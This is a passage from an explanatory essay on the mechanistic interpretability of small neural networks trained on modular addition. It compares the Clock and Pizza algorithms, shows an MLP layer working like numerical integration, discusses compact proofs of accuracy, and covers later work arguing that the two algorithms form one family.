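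Model A's score rules out the Clock, but it is weak evidence for the Pizza. Any method that starts by adding the embeddings would pass the test, and Model A's design makes it hard to start any other way. Model B's score is also higher than the Clock formula predicts. If Model B multiplied exactly, the cosine between the gradients would be cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)), which averages to 0 over all problems. Its score of 33% is too high to be an accident of sampling 100 cases, so Model B does not multiply exactly either.

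The other measure tests the distance factor. For the right answer, the Clock formula gives every problem the same score, while the Pizza formula gives |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)|. Zhong and colleagues grouped the problems by the difference between the inputs and calculated the standard deviation of the right answer's logit within each group. They then divided the average of these standard deviations by the logit's standard deviation over all problems. A result of 0 means the difference completely determines the score, and a result near 1 means it explains almost none of the variation.

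Distance irrelevance was 0.17 for Model A and 0.85 for Model B. Zhong and colleagues report that Pizza networks typically fall between 0 and 0.4, and Clock networks between 0.4 and 1. When the two measures disagree, they treat low distance irrelevance as the deciding sign of a Pizza and use gradient symmetricity to rule out a Clock. I think they are right to give distance irrelevance priority, because a network's design alone can produce symmetric gradients, whereas the distance pattern is a specific prediction of the Pizza formula.

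### Leaving the network one circle

Several circles working together can hide the weaknesses of each, so Zhong and colleagues also tested them separately. In a method they called circle isolation, they kept only the two principal components of the embeddings that hold one circle, then ran the rest of the network. This changes the start of the calculation and shows how the later layers respond, unlike the deletions Nanda made in a table of recorded activity.

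When only one circle was left in Model A, the Pizza formula explained 99.2% or 99.3% of the variance in all 205,379 logits, depending on the circle, and the Clock formula explained between 75.4% and 75.6%. The two formulas share a factor, so the Clock formula would explain about 80% of the variance even in a network that followed the Pizza formula exactly. The Clock formula's 75% is therefore no evidence that Model A does any clock-like addition.

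With only its first circle, Model A was 32.8% accurate overall, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular differences between the inputs, as the Pizza algorithm predicts. With its first six principal components, which hold three circles, its accuracy rose to 91.4%. Model B reached 100% with six components. With only one circle, Model B got only some problems right, but its accuracy did not vary with the difference between the inputs.

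Model B's scores varied with the sum of the inputs, which the Clock formula does not predict. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the model computes the summed angle almost without noise but reads the answer off imperfectly when it has only one circle. Problems with the same sum would then have the same error.

In *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test on a network without attention that receives the two embeddings side by side. They selected circles by frequency instead of by principal component. One circle could not solve the task, two left a considerable loss, and three brought the loss close to zero.

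Model A also has three smaller circles, each with twice the frequency of a main one. The numbers 30 and 4 are 29 steps apart on the circle of frequency 17 but one step apart on the circle of frequency 34, so the smaller circle works best on the problems where the main one is weakest. Zhong and colleagues called these smaller circles accompanying pizzas. They found that removing all three lowered accuracy only from 100% to 99.7%, and concluded that the finished network hardly relies on them. They do not explain why the three main circles alone reach 99.7% when the first six components reach 91.4%. They conjecture that the extra circles matter more early in training, before weight decay shrinks them. In another constant-attention network, removing one such circle after 600 epochs cut accuracy from 99.7% to 97.9%.

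Accuracy may understate what these circles do, because it only measures whether the right answer scores highest. Yip and colleagues trained their own constant-attention network and fitted both formulas to its logits with every circle in place. The Clock formula explained 98% of the variance and the Pizza formula only 86%. They traced the reversal to weaker waves at twice the main frequencies, which fill in the scores where the averaging is weak. So a network that averages can produce logits that look like a clock's. This weakens one piece of evidence for a Clock in the network that adds modulo 113, where the Clock formula explained 95% of the variance. That fit rules out a Pizza with only its main circles, but not one with extra circles of this kind.

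### Between the two designs

To find out what favours one algorithm over the other, Zhong and colleagues trained many networks between the two designs. They varied a setting they called the attention rate, which blends the two kinds of attention. A rate of 0 gives the constant weights of Model A, 1 gives the ordinary attention of Model B, and 0.5 gives an equal mixture. They also varied the width, the number of values in each embedding, from 32 to 512, and increased the number of neurons in proportion. They then compared the networks that had circular embeddings and solved every validation problem.

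Low attention rates mostly led to the Pizza and high rates to the Clock. In wider networks, the switch to the Clock happened at a higher rate. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to the linear layers, which become more capable as the network widens because they handle longer vectors, while each attention weight remains a single number. The linear layers therefore have more influence on a wide network's solution, which makes averaging more likely.

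A network with ordinary attention does not always learn a Clock. After several attempts at width 1,024, Zhong and colleagues obtained one that fits their definition of a Pizza, with an attention rate of 1, a distance irrelevance of 0.156 and a gradient symmetricity of 99.5%. In another network with ordinary attention, a pizza-like pattern appeared early in training and then gradually faded.

A lack of attention doesn't guarantee a Pizza either. Zhong and colleagues trained several simpler networks with no attention layer. A one-layer version that received the embeddings side by side generally had very high distance irrelevance, and it was less likely to form circles than a version that added them. This suggests that Model A averages because it adds the embeddings before they reach a ReLU.

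Some networks scored between a typical Clock and a typical Pizza. Zhong and colleagues suggest that these may be hybrids, in which some principal components work as a clock and others as a pizza. This is possible because each circle contributes its own cosines to the logits. But they base the suggestion on how gradually the scores change from one network to the next. Their evidence for Model A is more direct, because they isolated its circles and tested the formulas on each.

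### Networks without clean circles

Most of the trained networks do not appear in this comparison. Zhong and colleagues counted a network as circular if its circularity was at least 99.5%, and 34.31% of the one-layer networks that solved the task met that standard. Among networks with two, three and four layers, the shares were 9.95%, 11.55% and 6.08%. In one network without circular embeddings, the first principal component arranged the numbers roughly along a line. In another, the embeddings formed a looping three-dimensional curve. The study did not establish how these networks add.

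*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* offers an explanation for such pictures. In a network with modulus 91, the first principal component followed a wave of frequency 35 and the third a wave of frequency 8. Plotting one against the other gave a looping curve, even though each wave belongs to an ordinary circle. When both axes had the same frequency, the plot was a circle.

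This explains how the plots look but not the low circularity scores, because circularity tests each component separately. A component can also fail that test by mixing waves from two circles, which is possible when the circles are about the same size. Ding and colleagues found that principal components match the underlying circles only loosely, so they preferred Fourier analysis. The 34.31% is therefore the share of networks whose leading components are almost pure waves, and the share that uses circles in some form may be larger. The figure still matters for the clock analogy, because a researcher who plotted the first few components of a randomly chosen network from this one-layer group would often not see a circle.

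### The five commitments in 2023

Both networks' scores in the table are based on evidence available in 2023. In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues have since argued that the two designs implement the same algorithm.

| Commitment | Model A (constant attention) | Model B (ordinary attention) |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers at equal steps around a circle | Holds | Holds |
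| Angles add | Fails: the network averages points and then doubles an angle | Supported, but the multiplication is not exact |
| Candidates near the final angle score higher | Holds on each main circle | Plausible, but tested only for the right answer |
| One hand is enough | Fails: 32.8% accuracy with one circle | Fails: one circle solves only some problems |
| Distance between inputs makes no difference | Fails: distance irrelevance of 0.17 | Mostly holds: distance irrelevance of 0.85 |

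The failure to add angles is the easiest to miss, because a researcher who looked only for an internal state that points at the summed angle would find one in both networks. Model A has such a state after the doubling, but the state's strength depends on how far apart the inputs are on a circle, and it nearly vanishes when they are almost opposite each other.

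## A layer that works like numerical integration

After a Pizza network averages its two inputs, its MLP layer has to turn half the summed angle into the whole angle. Zhong and colleagues ran every pair of inputs through the layer and confirmed that it does this, but their test didn't show how. Yip and colleagues worked out the method using a network of nearly the same design, with modulus 59, 512 neurons and circles of frequency 12, 18, 21 and 22. They compare the layer to the rectangle rule taught in calculus, which estimates the area under a curve by cutting the base into strips, multiplying each strip's width by the curve's height at one point in the strip, and adding up the results. In the network, each neuron supplies one rectangle.

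### One neuron, one rectangle

Most neurons respond to a single circle. Half the summed angle, *s* = *w*(*a* + *b*)/2, gives the direction of the midpoint. If the midpoint is on the opposite side of the centre, doubling its angle gives the same result. Each neuron has a preferred direction θ, set by its input weights. Apart from a distance factor shared by every neuron on the circle, its output is ReLU(cos(*s* − θ)), which is 1 when the midpoint is in the preferred direction and 0 when it is 90° or more away.

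The neuron's output weights then add an amount proportional to cos(*wc* − 2θ) to the logit of each candidate *c*. A neuron that prefers the direction 60° therefore favours the candidate at 120°. This is where the doubling happens, and it is built into the weights. If the preferred directions cover the whole circle, the sum over neurons approximates

∫ ReLU(cos(*s* − θ)) cos(*wc* − 2θ) dθ = ⅔ cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)),

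where θ runs once around the circle. The right-hand side is the score that the Pizza algorithm needs, before the distance factor.

We can derive the integral's value by measuring each neuron's direction from the midpoint, using *x* = *s* − θ. The second cosine becomes cos(*wc* − 2*s* + 2*x*), which splits into cos(*wc* − 2*s*) cos 2*x* minus sin(*wc* − 2*s*) sin 2*x*. The sine term cancels because neurons on either side of the midpoint contribute opposite amounts. This leaves cos(*wc* − 2*s*) times the integral of cos *x* cos 2*x* from −90° to 90°, and that integral equals ⅔.

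The parts of the rectangle rule correspond to parts of the layer as follows:

- The position of a rectangle is the neuron's preferred direction θ.
- Its height is the value of ReLU(cos(*s* − θ)) cos(*wc* − 2θ) at that direction, so it changes with the problem and the candidate.
- Its width is the overall strength of the neuron's input and output weights, which stays the same for every problem.

### Adding 2 and 3 with six neurons

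Suppose the clock has twelve hours and the layer has six neurons, with preferred directions 60° apart. The numbers 2 and 3 are at 60° and 90°, so their midpoint is at 75°, and the answer, 5, is at 150°. Each rectangle is 2π/6 wide, or about 1.05. The table gives the rectangles' heights for the answer and its two neighbours.

| Preferred direction | Neuron's output | Height for 4 | Height for 5 | Height for 6 |
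|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.26 | −0.13 | −0.22 | −0.26 |
| 60° | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.48 |
| 120° | 0.71 | −0.35 | 0 | 0.35 |
| 180°, 240° and 300° | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum of heights × width | | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Exact integral | | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.58 |

The right answer scores highest, and its score is only 4% too low. But the errors raise 6's score relative to 4's, and the right answer's lead shrinks from 0.09 to 0.04. With twelve neurons, 4 and 6 both score 0.56, and the right answer's lead is back to 0.09.

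### How well the trained layer fits

In the main network, a single frequency explains more than 96% of the variance in most neurons' inputs and more than 98% of the variance in their output weights. The angle in the output weights is almost exactly twice the angle in the input weights, and a straight-line fit explains over 99% of the variance. When Yip and colleagues compared the layer's sums with the exact integral on every input, the error was between 3% and 5% of the integral's average size, depending on the circle.

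The neurons are spaced unevenly, unlike the sample points in textbook numerical integration. At frequency 12, the gaps between neighbouring directions average 0.054 radians with a standard deviation of 0.049, similar to the gaps between random points on a circle. However, a sum over that many equally weighted random samples would typically miss the integral by about a quarter. Training has evidently made the neurons' errors cancel more than random errors would, in some way that cannot be seen from the gaps.

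The account fits some networks less well. Of 151 networks trained from different random starts, 100 had matching main frequencies in the input and output weights of each relevant neuron. These 100 networks had 358 circles in total. On 82% of the circles, every error was below 0.1, compared with an average integral of 0.85.

### What the integral leaves out

ReLU(*z*) equals *z*/2 + |*z*|/2, and only the absolute value contributes to the integral, because the *z*/2 term cancels around the circle. In the trained layer, the *z*/2 term still affects the logits. It carries weaker waves, at twice the main frequencies, that make a Pizza network's logits look like a Clock network's. When Yip and colleagues kept only the absolute-value term, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the logits and the Clock formula 85%. The integral therefore describes the layer's main operation, but the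 weaker waves need a separate calculation.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, tested the role of the two halves more directly. They trained a two-layer ReLU network to add modulo 23, then replaced ReLU with other functions without retraining. With |*z*|, *z*² or *z*⁴, the network still got every problem right. With *z* or *z*³, its accuracy fell to about 4%, the same as guessing. The derivation above predicts this, because only its last step involves ReLU, and replacing ReLU with *z* or *z*³ makes the remaining integral zero.

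### Bounding the error without trying every input

An error of 3% to 5% is good evidence that the layer approximates the integral, but measuring it required running the layer on every input. Yip and colleagues set a stricter standard, that an explanation of the layer should let someone bound its behaviour with less computation than that. Running all 3,481 problems through the layer takes about 3,481 × 512 × 128, or 228 million, multiplications. They aimed for an amount of computation proportional to the number of weights plus the number of problems, which here is about 69,000.

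The integral makes it possible to bound the error without checking each combination of inputs and candidate separately, because the slope of the curve never exceeds 2 for any of them. At each point across a rectangle, the error is therefore at most twice the distance to the sampled point, and adding up these limits across the width bounds the rectangle's total error. This calculation uses only the neurons' directions and widths, so one pass over the neurons covers all 205,379 combinations.

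For *N* evenly spaced neurons, the bound is 2π²/*N*. For the six neurons above, that is 3.3, although the true error for the candidate 5 was 0.03. The integral is never larger than 0.67, so the bound isn't useful until there are about 30 neurons.

The trained layer has enough neurons for a useful bound on the error, but not a tight one. The bound, which includes the small mismatch between the output angles and the doubled input angles, was 70%, 49%, 54% and 48% of the integral's average size on the four circles. A bound below 100% is better than assuming that the layer outputs nothing. Errors this large could still put a wrong answer first, so the bound does not prove that the network adds correctly. It also omits the *z*/2 half, the neurons' constant terms and the paths that bypass the layer.

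Jason Gross, one of the researchers, called these bounds "kind of bad" in episode 40 of AXRP (Filan, 2025). He said the team knew which directions the network used but not why they approximate the integral so well. He had repeatedly found that when he could not shorten such a proof, there was something about the network he did not understand.

### From an explanation to a proof

The standard comes from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024). A compact proof consists of a program that takes a network's weights and returns a number, and a mathematical argument that, for any weights, this number is no higher than the network's true accuracy. The proof's length is roughly the amount of computation that running the program takes.

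Two proofs about a network's accuracy require no understanding of how it works. Running the network on every input proves its exact accuracy but takes the most computation, while stating that its accuracy is at least 0% takes none. An explanation of the network is useful if it allows a proof that is much shorter than checking every input and much more informative than the 0% bound.

Gross and colleagues tried this on 151 small transformers without MLP layers. Each receives four numbers from 0 to 63 and has to return the largest. The networks pay more attention to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. Attention forms a weighted average, so a mixture of smaller numbers can't distort the output more than the worst of them would alone. The proof therefore only has to check sequences containing the largest number, the last number and at most one other. A shorter proof also uses the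 finding that attention depends mainly on a number's size, and treats all sufficiently small numbers as one case.

| Proof | Operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group the small numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder bound on sums of two parts | 2 million | 34.9% |
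| Simplify the path that bypasses attention, with a crude bound on the remainder | 2 million | 0.0003% |

The second proof needs about four million times less computation than the first and loses less than five percentage points. The shorter proofs lose far more, because a proof must allow for the worst case in everything the explanation does not cover. In effect, such a proof is an ablation that sets the unexplained parts to their most damaging values instead of to a constant.

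This is why a poor explanation leads to a loose bound or a long proof. If someone claims that the network attends to the last number, the real mechanism falls into the unexplained remainder, and assuming the worst case for that remainder makes the bound too loose to be useful. "The network finds the largest number" is true but too vague to provide a shortcut for checking the weights, so the proof has to try inputs one by one. Among the real networks, those in which a single component accounted more completely for the attention scores also tended to get tighter bounds from proofs of the same length.

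*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs as a way to assess an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) uses compact proofs to compare rival explanations of networks that combine permutations.

An explanation can still be right when the bound it gives is weak. Gross and colleagues found that small leftovers in several weight matrices hardly affected the real network, but that their worst possible combined effect was orders of magnitude larger. Proving that such leftovers are harmless can take a lot of computation even when they are. Gross told Filan that current interpretability looks "horrible" if judged strictly by compact proofs, but he thought the field was doing decently at the easier task of discovering structure. ARC's *AlgZoo* uses a related test that doesn't require a guarantee.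 It compares how close an estimate of a network's accuracy comes to the true figure with how much computation the estimate takes.

### Integration as a description

The comparison with integration is closer than the comparison with a clock in one important respect, because it specifies what each neuron contributes and the network differs from the ideal by a measured 3% to 5%.

The integral is how the researchers describe the sum. A poster by Yip, Agrawal and Gross, *ReLU MLPs Can Compute Numerical Integration*, lists the 44 neurons in one such group. The first computes ReLU(0.530*x* − 1.135*y* + 0.253) from two coordinates, and its output has a weight of 1.326 in one direction of the result. The other 43 have the same form. No neuron represents a curve or an area, and the layer does not sort the neurons by direction. The researchers had to do that sorting before they could draw the rectangles.

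He and colleagues describe the same pattern of weights as majority voting. Each neuron contributes the right signal plus unwanted terms that depend on its own direction, and these terms cancel when the directions are spread around the circle. The cancellation doesn't require infinitely many neurons, since three evenly spaced ones give exactly the right cosine if a square replaces ReLU. Both descriptions explain the cancellation, but the integral also gives a way to bound the error that remains when the neurons are unevenly spaced.

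## Whether the clock and the pizza are two algorithms or one

Two papers from 2025 argue that the Clock and the Pizza are one algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, by McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, proposed a template in May that fits both. In December, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that internal states form nearly the same shapes in the two kinds of network. Both papers defend the universality hypothesis, the idea that networks trained on the same task reach similar internal solutions. The two networks that Zhong and colleagues trained had looked like a counterexample.

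### A sum of two waves

Both papers start from a neuron's pre-activation, the total that reaches it before ReLU. In networks with one hidden layer, McCracken and colleagues found that for most neurons this total is close to

cos(*wa* + φ) + cos(*wb* + ψ),

where *w* = 2π*k*/*p* for a circle of frequency *k*. The neuron adds a wave in *a* to a wave in *b* of the same frequency. The angles φ and ψ are the phases, which set where each wave peaks. The neuron's output weights follow a third wave, cos(*wc* + φ + ψ), over the candidate answers. McCracken and colleagues call this a simple neuron. On a twelve-hour clock with frequency 1, a simple neuron that responds most strongly to *a* = 2 and *b* = 3 gives its largest output weight to 5.

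The neurons that Yip and colleagues compared to rectangles are simple neurons with equal phases. If φ = ψ, the sum equals 2 cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2 + φ), which is the Pizza's distance factor times a wave in the direction of the midpoint.

Nanda and colleagues, by contrast, needed products of cosines to describe the neurons in the network that adds modulo 113. But they fitted the neurons' output after ReLU, and applying ReLU to a sum of cosines introduces products of cosines, so both formulas can correctly describe the same neuron.

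McCracken and colleagues tested their formula by substituting it for the real neurons in networks with one to four layers. They did this across a grid of learning rates and weight decays, with ten random starts per setting. Accuracy stayed at 100% in all ten runs over much of the grid. In transformers with several layers, the neurons after the first layer also needed waves in *a* + *b*.

### The Chinese Remainder Theorem on a clock

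The template takes its name from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which applies when a modulus is a product of numbers with no common factor, such as 12 = 3 × 4. A number's remainders modulo 3 and modulo 4 then determine its remainder modulo 12, so 10 + 3 can be split into two smaller problems, one modulo 3 and one modulo 4.

1. Modulo 3, the inputs leave 1 and 0, so the answer leaves 1. The candidates are 1, 4, 7 and 10.
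2. Modulo 4, the inputs leave 2 and 3, which add up to 5, so the answer leaves 1. The candidates are 1, 5 and 9.
3. Only 1 is on both lists.

Equally spaced sets like these are cosets, and a circle can put all the members of a coset at the same position. On a twelve-hour dial, frequency 4 has only three positions, and 1, 4, 7 and 10 share one of them. Frequency 3 has four positions, and 1, 5 and 9 share one. If the correct answer is 1, either circle alone leaves it tied with other numbers. Adding the two cosines breaks the tie, because 1 scores 2 and the next highest, 4 and 10, score 1.

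### Approximate cosets

A prime modulus such as 59 has no factors other than 1 and itself, so every number has its own position on every circle. McCracken and colleagues therefore group numbers that lie close together on a circle instead of numbers that share a position. On the circle of frequency 17, neighbouring numbers differ by 7, because 17 × 7 = 119, which is one more than twice 59. The researchers call 7 the circle's step size. An approximate coset consists of a starting number and the numbers reached by taking some of these steps in each direction.

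The table gives the approximate cosets around the answer 34, two steps each way, on the three main circles of Model A, the Pizza network.

| Frequency | Step size | Approximate coset around 34 |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 7 | 20, 27, 34, 41, 48 |
| 3 | 20 | 53, 14, 34, 54, 15 |
| 44 | 55 (the same as going back 4) | 42, 38, 34, 30, 26 |

Only 34 is in all three rows. The approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem generalises this procedure. Each of several random frequencies has a group of simple neurons that respond to approximate cosets containing the answer, and the network adds up their contributions.

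Adding the scores matters more than the name suggests. Each circle scores the candidates by a cosine, which is positive for the 29 numbers within a quarter turn of the right answer. Intersecting these sets still leaves nine candidates with positive scores on all three circles. With equal weights, the right answer, 34, totals 3, and the next-highest candidates, 14 and 54, total 1.94 each. The approximate version therefore only ranks wrong answers lower, whereas the exact theorem eliminates them.

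### How many circles the template needs

McCracken and colleagues also estimated how many random frequencies, *m*, are enough. They wanted the right answer to lead every other candidate by more than δ*m*, with probability at least ρ, and arrived at

*m* > (2 ln *p* − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

For modulus 59, a success probability of 0.9 and a margin of δ = 0.25, the right-hand side is 11.37/1.53, or about 7.4, so the network needs eight frequencies. Doubling the modulus adds only about 0.9 to the right-hand side. In trained networks with moduli from under 10 to several thousand, the number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus.

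Model A has only three main circles. With equal weights, they give the right answer a lead of 1.06, which exceeds a quarter of the maximum score of 3. A well-chosen set of frequencies can be smaller than a random one. The formula is also only an estimate, because its derivation replaces each cosine with a parabola, which overstates how far the wrong answers fall behind.

Networks that feed one-hot lists straight into a single hidden layer are an exception. They learn every available frequency, so a network trained with modulus 59 learns 29. Adding a second layer or a trainable embedding reduces the number to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why.

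The logarithmic growth is weak evidence for remainders in particular, because any method that adds cosines from several circles needs enough circles to separate the right answer from the wrong ones. The Clock and the Pizza both add cosines this way.

### Discs and doughnuts

The December paper asks what shape the pre-activations form when we consider all the neurons of one frequency together. The answer depends on the phases. If each neuron's two phases are equal, its pre-activation expands to

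(cos *wa* + cos *wb*) cos φ − (sin *wa* + sin *wb*) sin φ.

Each neuron has its own φ, but all of them use the same two quantities in brackets, which are twice the coordinates of the midpoint. The problems therefore fill a disc, as in the Pizza algorithm.

If the phases are independent, the neurons together preserve four quantities: cos *wa*, sin *wa*, cos *wb* and sin *wb*. The first two give the position of *a* on a circle and the last two give the position of *b*. The possible pairs of positions form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Adding the coordinates for *a* to those for *b* flattens the torus into the disc. On a twelve-hour clock, 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 are separate points on the torus, but both land at the centre of the disc.

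Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues proved that simple neurons produce one of these two shapes, provided the phases for the two inputs have the same distribution. The Clock would instead produce a bare circle, with each problem at the angle *w*(*a* + *b*). They remark that the Clock is theoretically plausible but doesn't occur naturally. The theorem alone can't establish that absence, because it assumes simple neurons, which by definition contain no product of *a* and *b*. The case against the Clock depends on whether real networks meet that assumption.

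For a direct check, they downloaded the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had released and examined the neurons of frequency 17 in Model A and frequency 21 in Model B, the example of a Clock. In both, two principal components explained more than 99% of the variance, and the points filled a disc. The percentage rules out a torus, which needs four components. It doesn't rule out a Clock, whose circle would also need only two, but the filled interior is evidence against one.

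### 703 networks of each design

They then compared four network designs. One had constant attention, one had ordinary attention, and two had no attention, with one of these adding the embeddings and the other receiving them side by side. According to the appendices, they trained 703 networks of each design, or 2,812 in all, although the main text reads as if 703 were the total.

For every neuron, the researchers recorded the pair (*a*, *b*) that activated it most. A simple neuron with equal phases peaks where *a* = *b*. A neuron that responded only to the sum would be equally active along a line of pairs, so its recorded peak would usually lie away from *a* = *b*. The peaks clustered around *a* = *b* in both attention designs but were widely scattered in the side-by-side networks.

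To compare these distributions, they used the maximum mean discrepancy, which is 0 for identical distributions. The plot's caption gives 0.0237 for the two attention designs, but a table in the appendix gives 0.0338 for the same comparison. Both values are much smaller than the 0.17 and 0.20 between the attention designs and the side-by-side networks. The difference between the two attention designs is still statistically significant because there are so many neurons.

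One difference was that in the networks with ordinary attention, a few first-layer neurons also contained a wave in *a* + *b*. Attention performs some of the Clock's multiplication in these networks, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues describe it as a weak nonlinearity.

### The 2023 scores, measured again

If the two designs are so alike, the results on the 2023 measures need another explanation. An appendix to the December paper recalculates gradient symmetricity and distance irrelevance. For the gradients, it uses every combination of inputs and candidate instead of a sample of 100. Networks that add their embeddings scored at one extreme, and those that place them side by side scored near the other. Networks with ordinary attention covered a wide range in between and overlapped with those with constant attention.

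Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the measures mainly detect whether neurons have unequal phases. Networks with constant attention score closer to pure addition because unequal phases are harder for them to learn. For ordinary attention, the scores also depend on how well a network's frequencies complement each other. This would explain why Zhong and colleagues saw a gradual change as they adjusted the attention rate. A network with an intermediate score may have phases that agree less closely, rather than a hybrid of two mechanisms.

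However, the appendix goes too far in describing the two attention designs as very close under all the measures. The discrepancy between them was 0.775 on gradient symmetricity, which the paper's table labels a very strong difference, and 0.208 on distance irrelevance.

Model B is also hard to fit into this account. Its disc implies nearly equal phases, which should give high symmetricity and low distance irrelevance, but Zhong and colleagues measured a symmetricity of 33% and a distance irrelevance of 0.85. Both sets of measurements could be correct. The gradients measure how the network responds to altered embeddings that it never normally receives. Waves at twice the main frequencies can also hide the distance effect in the final scores, as Yip and colleagues found in a constant-attention network. Nobody has shown that this happens in Model B.

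### What the phases change

Theoretical work from 2026 makes clearer why the phases matter. He and colleagues studied a network that uses the same input weights for both numbers, so its phases are equal by construction. With a square in place of ReLU, the distance factor is also squared, and the useful part of each neuron's contribution to candidate *c* is

cos²(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = ½ cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) + ¼ cos(*w*(2*a* − *c*)) + ¼ cos(*w*(2*b* − *c*)).

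Each of the three terms peaks at a different candidate answer. If the network uses all frequencies equally, 3 + 10 modulo 23 produces a peak at the right answer, 13, and two false peaks half as high at 6 and 20. The network still answers correctly. The false peaks come from averaging, and a Clock would not produce them.

Independent phases remove that trace. In Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, the phases of each ReLU neuron are independent and random. Each neuron still responds more to some distances between the inputs than to others, but the preferred distance varies from neuron to neuron. On average, a neuron contributes

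(4/(3π²)) cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)),

with no distance factor. This is the Clock's logit, although no part of the network multiplied the inputs before they reached the neurons.

The same proof shows that one nonzero frequency is enough if the network has enough neurons. For modulus 59, the proof guarantees this only for networks with at least about 590 million neurons, because a single frequency gives the correct answer only a tiny lead over the wrong ones.

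Which of these solutions a network learns depends on training. Wang and colleagues show that, early on, each frequency within a neuron grows almost independently of the others. The fastest-growing frequency comes to dominate, and its output phase approaches the sum of its two input phases. Weight decay eliminates neurons that grow too slowly. In a test with modulus 7 and 50 neurons, about half developed a dominant frequency, and the simplified equations correctly predicted that frequency in 93% of those neurons. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports the same relation between phases, with frequencies spread evenly across the neurons.

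Wang and colleagues also used the method to predict a result in advance, which a LessWrong commenter had said was missing from the original clock work. For XOR, an operation that compares two numbers bit by bit, they derived from the training data that the weights should form Hadamard patterns, built from +1 and −1, instead of smooth waves. The trained networks developed those patterns.

The single smooth wave does not fit every network equally well. In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, Swaroop (2026) trained ReLU networks on one-hot lists with modulus 97 and found input weights that switch between two levels, like a square wave. A cosine can explain at most about 81% of the variance of an ideal square wave, so the simple neuron model is only a rough fit here, although the phases still add. In networks whose training data had 30% wrong labels, accuracy on unseen problems rose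 from 0.4% to 95.8% when Swaroop replaced the weights with ideal waves of the same frequencies and phases.

Memana (2026) proved in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* that a neuron need not settle on one frequency. A single ReLU neuron, trained without weight decay, can switch off permanently or end up responding to only one problem. Its weights are then spread over all frequencies, equally in the simplest cases. This doesn't contradict the findings for wide networks, since a lone neuron can't learn the whole addition table, but it means that the task alone doesn't force each neuron onto a single frequency.

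### Where the two sides disagree

The May paper hardly contradicts Zhong and colleagues, because it describes networks at a more general level. McCracken and colleagues compare their template to a search procedure that programmers can implement with different data structures, and they accept that very different pizza and clock circuits could carry it out. They even place the template at Marr's top level, which describes the function being computed, whereas Zhong and colleagues were distinguishing algorithms.

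The December paper does contradict the 2023 account about Model B. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues read that account as saying that attention forms the summed angle before the neurons receive any input. On the circle they plotted, the neurons receive an average instead, so Model B is not a Clock if their reading of the term is right.

But Nanda and colleagues had described a looser version of the Clock, in which the neurons do most of the multiplication for three of the five circles. Simple neurons followed by ReLU are one way to do that multiplication. The December result rules out a network that finishes multiplying before its neurons, but not one that uses its neurons to multiply. In *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, a conference summary of the work, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues say that both designs contain Pizza neurons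 in the first layer and Clock interactions in later layers and the logits. This claim is easier to defend than the remark that the Clock does not occur naturally.

More recent work often describes the computation in terms that fit either algorithm. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) says only that the hidden neurons combine the inputs into cosines and sines of *k*(*a* + *b*), which both a Clock and a Pizza eventually do.

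The evidence favours treating the clock and the pizza as one family of mechanisms that differ in how closely their phases agree. The 2023 distinction still matters, because a circle fails on inputs that lie opposite each other when the phases agree but not when they are independent. Predicting a network's mistakes therefore requires knowing how closely its phases agree, as well as which family its mechanism belongs to.

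### What the template rules out

The template might fit every network because it excludes very little. McCracken and colleagues proved that simple neurons activate only on approximate cosets, but they acknowledge in an appendix that every sinusoidal function satisfies the theorem. The definition of an approximate coset also allows runs of any length and any step size. For example, a neuron that fires when the first number is above 40 fires on 41 to 58, which is an approximate coset with step size 1, even if the network is comparing magnitudes and does not represent numbers on a circle.

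The comparison with remainders is similarly hard to refute. With modulus 66, which is 2 × 3 × 11, the networks tended to learn frequencies that give exact cosets, and McCracken and colleagues count this as strong evidence for the template. With modulus 91, which is 7 × 13, networks without attention showed no such tendency across 100,000 random starts. In the appendix, the researchers also count this result as strong evidence, because the networks behaved as they did with the prime modulus 89. The choice of frequencies doesn't test the template if both the tendency and its absence support it.

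The simple neuron model is more informative. It rules out both a lookup table with one neuron for each problem and a first layer that receives only the summed angle. Swaroop's square waves also show that the model can fit poorly. The model's formula and its phases are therefore the best-supported part of the reanalysis, while the Chinese Remainder Theorem is a looser analogy for how the circles combine.

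### The five commitments after the reanalysis

The table updates the 2023 scores and adds a network whose phases are independent, as in the theory of Wang and colleagues.

| Commitment | Model A (constant attention) | Model B (ordinary attention) | Independent phases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers at equal steps around a circle | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Angles add | Fails: the neurons receive an average | Fails before the neurons, on the circle examined | Holds after the neurons |
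| Candidates near the final angle score higher | Holds on each main circle | Plausible, but tested only for the right answer | Holds on each circle, averaged over many neurons |
| One hand is enough | Fails | Fails | True in theory, but only with an enormous number of neurons |
| Distance between inputs makes no difference | Fails | Mostly holds in the scores, though the disc suggests otherwise | Holds, averaged over many neurons |

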